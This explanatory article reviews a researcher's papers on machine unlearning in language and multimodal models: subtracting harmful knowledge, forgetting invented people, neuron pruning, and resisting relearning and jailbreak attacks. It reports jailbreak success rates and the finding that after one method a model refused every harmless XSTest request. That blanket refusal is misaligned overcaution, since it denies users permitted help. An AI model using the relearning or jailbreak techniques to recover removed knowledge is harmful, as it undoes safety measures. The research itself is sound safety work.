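The researchers also tried five existing safeguards on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model. The most effective, an added instruction called DPP, raised the model's safety score from 2.42 to 3.74 in the gradual conversations and barely changed its helpfulness. But in the conversations that began with a harmful aim, the model identified that aim only 54% of the time with DPP, down from 76%. Liu and colleagues concluded that DPP had made the model more cautious but no better at recognizing danger. Jiang is the last of the seven authors.

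## Why did he turn to machine unlearning, and what has the work shown?

Jiang has published on machine unlearning since February 2024, mostly with Zheyuan Liu, a Notre Dame student who is first or joint first author of five of the papers. Their methods usually do less damage to a model than earlier ones for a similar amount of forgetting. But the knowledge can come back. After 100 steps of further training, a model treated with their newest method could again answer questions about a book series it was supposed to have forgotten.

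### The reasons for unlearning

Jiang doesn't appear to have given an interview or talk, or written an essay, about his views on AI risk. The unlearning papers give reasons for the work, but those reasons come from all of their authors jointly.

The first paper, *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Dou and colleagues, 2024), aimed to stop LLMs from answering harmful requests. The usual remedy was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model toward the ones they prefer. This takes a lot of computing, and the raters can judge badly. Liu, Dou and colleagues argued that unlearning would take less computing and be easier to use, but existing unlearning methods also worsened a model's answers to ordinary questions.

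Later papers put more emphasis on privacy and copyright. The survey *Machine Unlearning in Generative AI* (Liu, Dou and colleagues, 2024) cites laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. Because of such laws, people may ask a company to remove their data from models it has already trained.

Another, simpler explanation is that Liu probably brought the subject to Jiang. Liu co-wrote an unlearning paper in 2023 without Jiang, and two of his co-authors on it, Guangyao Dou and Yijun Tian, also worked on the 2024 paper.

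### Subtracting harmful knowledge

The 2024 method, called SKU, deliberately makes a copy of the model worse, measures how its parameters changed, and then moves the original the opposite way. The copy's training has three parts:

- It learns harmful answers to harmful questions.
- It learns to answer each harmful question with random harmful answers to other questions, which gives it a wider range of harmful material.
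- Its answers to ordinary questions are meant to move away from the original model's, so that the subtraction will push them back.

The last step is

new model = original − (harmful copy − original)

For example, if a parameter is 0.50 in the original and 0.53 in the harmful copy, it becomes 0.47.

Liu and colleagues tested SKU on three open models. On Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, the share of harmful answers to harmful questions fell from 57% to 3%, as judged by OpenAI's GPT-4. On harmful questions that weren't used in the unlearning, it fell from 55% to 3.5%. The random answers accounted for much of the drop, since the rate was 28.5% without them.

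The main competing method was gradient ascent, which runs ordinary training backwards to make unwanted answers less likely. It reduced harmful answers to 2% but left the model writing nonsense. The resulting model's perplexity, a score that rises as text becomes less fluent, was over 1,000 on ordinary questions, compared with 24.9 for SKU and 19.8 for the original model.

But fluent answers aren't necessarily good. The researchers also scored how closely each model's answers to ordinary questions resembled the original's. The original scored 0.85, SKU −1.21 and gradient ascent −2.12. SKU had evidently changed the ordinary answers a lot, but the score doesn't measure whether they were still correct. Liu and colleagues didn't test SKU against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The models are now obsolete, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

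### What counts as forgetting

SKU was meant to stop a model from producing harmful output, whatever the model had learned it from, so the harmful questions in the forget set didn't have to come from the model's training data. Older unlearning research instead tried to make a model behave as if it had never seen particular examples.

The 2024 survey made the newer aim into a definition. The forget set consists of unwanted outputs, and the model shouldn't produce them in response to any prompt. Liu and colleagues proposed three measures, each from 0 to 1:

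- **Accuracy** is the share of known unwanted outputs that no prompt can bring out.
- **Generalizability** is the same share for related unwanted outputs that weren't used in the unlearning.
- **Locality** is the share of retain-set examples on which the model gives the same output as before.

Locality means that a model answers ordinary questions the same way after unlearning as it did before, even if those answers were wrong. SKU changed the model's answers to such questions, which lowers its locality.

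"No prompt" is difficult to verify because a test can only try some prompts. The GenRead results had already shown that a model can hold facts that a direct question doesn't bring out. A model that passes a test may have lost the knowledge, or it may only have stopped revealing it in response to the questions tested. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the field as in its early stages, with basic problems in how to define and evaluate unlearning.

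### Forgetting invented people

It's hard to test whether a model has forgotten a real person, because nobody knows everything its training data contained about them. *Protecting Privacy in Multimodal Large Language Models with MLLMU-Bench* (Liu, Dou and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by using 500 invented people. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote their profiles, and an image generator supplied their faces. The researchers trained a multimodal model on all 500 profiles and then tried to make it forget 25, 50 or 75 of them.

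Each person is the subject of 14 questions, half with a picture and half with text only. The questions are multiple choice, free response or fill-in-the-blank. The forget set covers the people the model should forget, and the retain set covers the other invented people. A further test set contains reworded questions about the forgotten people and pictures of their faces from new angles, to check whether the model has only stopped responding to the exact originals. Questions about 153 real celebrities are used to check whether unlearning has damaged what the model knew before.

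Liu and colleagues found that methods that made a model forget more also tended to damage it more. When they used gradient ascent to remove 50 people from LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model, multiple-choice accuracy fell by 5.3 percentage points on the forget set, 4.8 on the retain set, and 9.2 on the celebrities, who had nothing to do with the task. Simply instructing the model not to reveal private information did little damage but also hid very little.

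Unlearning also worked unevenly between pictures and text. A model might stop answering a question when it came with a person's photograph but still answer the same question in text alone. Unlearning from text alone removed more information about the person from open-ended and fill-in-the-blank answers, but it also did more damage to open-ended answers about other people.

### Removing neurons

Liu, Dou and colleagues followed up with *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025). They suspected that pictures and text activate different neurons, the small units of a neural network that each output a number, called an activation. If so, unlearning from only one kind of input would miss knowledge that the model could still retrieve from the other.

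Their method, MANU, gives each neuron an importance score on the forget set and another on the retain set. Each score adds up four measures. Three of them compare the neuron's behavior on questions with pictures and questions without: how strong its activations are on average, how often they are well away from zero, and how large their squares are. The fourth is how much the activations vary. The first of these is

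|average with pictures − average with text only| / (average with pictures + average with text only)

A neuron that averages 0.9 with pictures and 0.3 with text gets 0.6 / 1.2 = 0.5. MANU then divides the neuron's total on the forget set by its total on the retain set. A neuron with totals of 2.0 and 0.5 scores 4, while one with totals of 2.0 and 2.0 scores 1. MANU sets the weights of the highest-scoring neurons, usually the top 2%, to zero.

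The table shows multiple-choice accuracy for LLaVA-1.5-7B after each method was applied to remove 50 people. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set. Negative preference optimization (NPO) is similar to gradient ascent but gentler, and treats the unwanted answers as ones the model should avoid.

| Method | Forget set (lower is better) | Retain set | Celebrities |
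|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 49.2% | 46.7% | 51.8% |
| Instruction only | 48.4% | 46.0% | 51.6% |
| NPO | 47.4% | 44.8% | 47.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 43.9% | 41.9% | 42.6% |
| Gradient difference | 41.6% | 43.7% | 40.9% |
| MANU, 2% of neurons | 38.4% | 44.9% | 48.0% |
| MANU, 5% of neurons | 37.8% | 41.6% | 45.0% |
| MANU, 10% of neurons | 34.8% | 34.2% | 43.1% |

Removing 2% of neurons with MANU caused more forgetting than any of the earlier methods and less damage than most of them. Raising the share from 2% to 10% lowered accuracy on the forget set by only another 3.6 points but lowered it on the retain set by 10.7 points.

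Even so, 38.4% is probably far from complete forgetting. In *Visual-Guided Key-Token Regularization for Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning*, Cai, Ye and colleagues (2026) used the same benchmark and found that a model that had never seen the profiles scored 25.2% on the forget set. The questions may differ somewhat between the two papers, but the gap is large. In Cai and colleagues' tests, gradient ascent lowered the forget-set score to 25.3%, but the overlap between the model's answers about the retained people and the correct answers also fell, from 49.7% to 20.6%.

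MANU's scoring may also overlook neurons that respond equally to a person's photograph and to text about them. Three of the four measures are zero for such a neuron, however closely it is tied to that person. Liu and colleagues called MANU "a preliminary study" and left its resistance to attacks for later work.

### Can the knowledge come back?

*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) had already listed lasting removal among the field's main technical challenges, along with identifying the right knowledge to remove and measuring the effects of removing it. In a relearning attack, someone trains the unlearned model a little further on some of the forgotten material. If the knowledge was only suppressed, it can return quickly.

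In *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*, Yan, Liu and Jiang (2025) tried to prevent both relearning and jailbreaks. Their method, PRISM, has three main parts.

To resist jailbreaks, PRISM uses a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether the content is harmful. The researchers also train the probe on slightly altered activations, so that small shifts don't change its predictions. They then train the model until the probe classes its activations on the forget set as harmless. This is meant to move those activations further from the ones a jailbreak needs to produce.

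To resist relearning, PRISM looks for parameters where small changes make little difference. For a forget loss ℓ, which is lower when the model has forgotten more, it minimizes roughly

ℓ + ρ × (steepness of ℓ)

Here ρ is the size of the change the model should withstand. A few training steps could undo the forgetting on a steep slope, while an attacker has to go further on flat ground.

The third part protects the model's utility. Each forgetting step changes the parameters in some direction, and PRISM removes the part of that change that lies along the retain set's direction. For example, in a model with two parameters, if the forgetting step is (3, 4) and the retain set's direction is (1, 0), PRISM keeps (0, 4). If the step is small enough, performance on the retain set stays about the same.

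One test used a model trained on the Harry Potter books. It measured verbatim recall, or how well the model continues a passage word for word, and knowledge of what happens in the books. The table shows both after a relearning attack, with lower scores meaning less recovery. Task Vector, a simpler subtraction method than SKU, had hardly made the model forget anything, so its scores are roughly those of a model that still knows the books. SAM+NPO combines NPO with an earlier way of finding flat ground.

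| Method | Verbatim, 50 steps | Knowledge, 50 steps | Verbatim, 100 steps | Knowledge, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task Vector | 99.2 | 33.5 | 99.2 | 34.3 |
| NPO | 3.2 | 0.3 | 20.6 | 34.1 |
| SAM+NPO | 3.5 | 0.0 | 15.6 | 35.4 |
| PRISM | 0.7 | 0.3 | 6.8 | 33.0 |

PRISM clearly did best at keeping the model from reciting the books, which matters for copyright. It also kept the model more useful early in the attack, scoring 46.6 on the retain set after 50 steps, compared with 32.6 for NPO. But after 100 steps, its knowledge score was almost the same as for the model that had barely forgotten anything.

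Some of that could be new learning from the attack's own training text. But when the attack used only a quarter of the forget set, PRISM's knowledge score still reached 37.5 after 100 steps, slightly above SAM+NPO's 33.6, so much of the knowledge had probably stayed in the model.

The jailbreak results were also mixed. On questions about dangerous biology, PRISM cut the success rate of one automated attack from 18% to zero. An attack spread over several conversation turns still worked 20% of the time, down from 24%, and one that supplies the beginning of the model's answer worked 29% of the time, down from 38%. Yan and colleagues also ran XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous. After PRISM, the model refused every request, up from 88% before.

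### Damage to related knowledge

These refusals fit a wider criticism that unlearning harms knowledge close to the target. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual tests, including MLLMU-Bench, miss this harm because their questions are too different from the forget set.

You, Chen and colleagues used a common method called RMU to make LLaVA-1.5-7B forget harmful content. They tested the model with harmless prompts they had written to share only the general form of that content, such as a set of step-by-step instructions. The model's scores on general tests fell only modestly, but the quality of its answers to these prompts fell by more than 79%. With the team's own method, the model kept over 98% of its original quality. The team didn't test MANU or PRISM, so it's unclear how large the loss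 in quality would be in models that use Jiang's methods.

Cai and colleagues found a similar problem at the level of single words. They tried to make a model forget an invented person from MLLMU-Bench by using gradient ascent. Afterward, the model began the sentence with "This am" and no longer predicted its ordinary words, but it could still produce the private detail, the city of Copenhagen. Gradient ascent penalizes every word of an unwanted answer equally, so it can damage the grammar without removing the private information.

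A better method might fix both of these problems. A more basic difficulty, as *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* points out, is that the same facts in biology or computer security can be useful to one person and harmful in the hands of another. A model may also combine individually harmless facts into something dangerous. Removing all of these facts would remove much that is useful, so unlearning can't be a complete safety measure.

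Jiang's later papers only partly address these criticisms. PRISM makes verbatim text much harder to recover and protects the retain set better than competing methods. But it doesn't stop knowledge from returning, and how well it preserves the model's utility depends on what the retain set covers.

### The Coefficient Giving grant and the size of the turn

In October 2025 Jiang announced that Coefficient Giving, a US grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, was supporting the project "Probing-Guided Robust Unlearning". This is almost certainly the research behind PRISM, whose full name begins "Probe-guided". In their paper, Yan and colleagues thank Coefficient Giving, the NSF and the Tech Ethics Lab, where Jiang is a program chair.

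Neither the announcement nor the paper gives the amount, but two similar grants from May 2025 suggest a likely range. Good Ventures' *Carnegie Mellon University — Robust AI Unlearning Techniques* (2025) records $584,108 over two years for research led by Virginia Smith and Steven Wu, and Good Ventures' *Grants Database* lists $484,000 for Michigan State University. The Carnegie Mellon grant came from a call for proposals in technical AI safety, and Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025) lists the call's 21 research areas. Jiang's grant may have come from the same call, but the only evidence for this is its subject and timing.

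Unlearning is still a small part of his work. Of the 32 recent papers he listed in April 2026, four are about it: those on MLLMU-Bench, MANU and PRISM, and a 2025 paper on removing biased knowledge from LLMs. He listed the same number on molecules and materials. His research summary doesn't mention unlearning by name, but it does include controlling AI so that it acts under "moral, ethical, or rational guidelines". That seems to be the closest he has come to a public statement of his own on AI safety.
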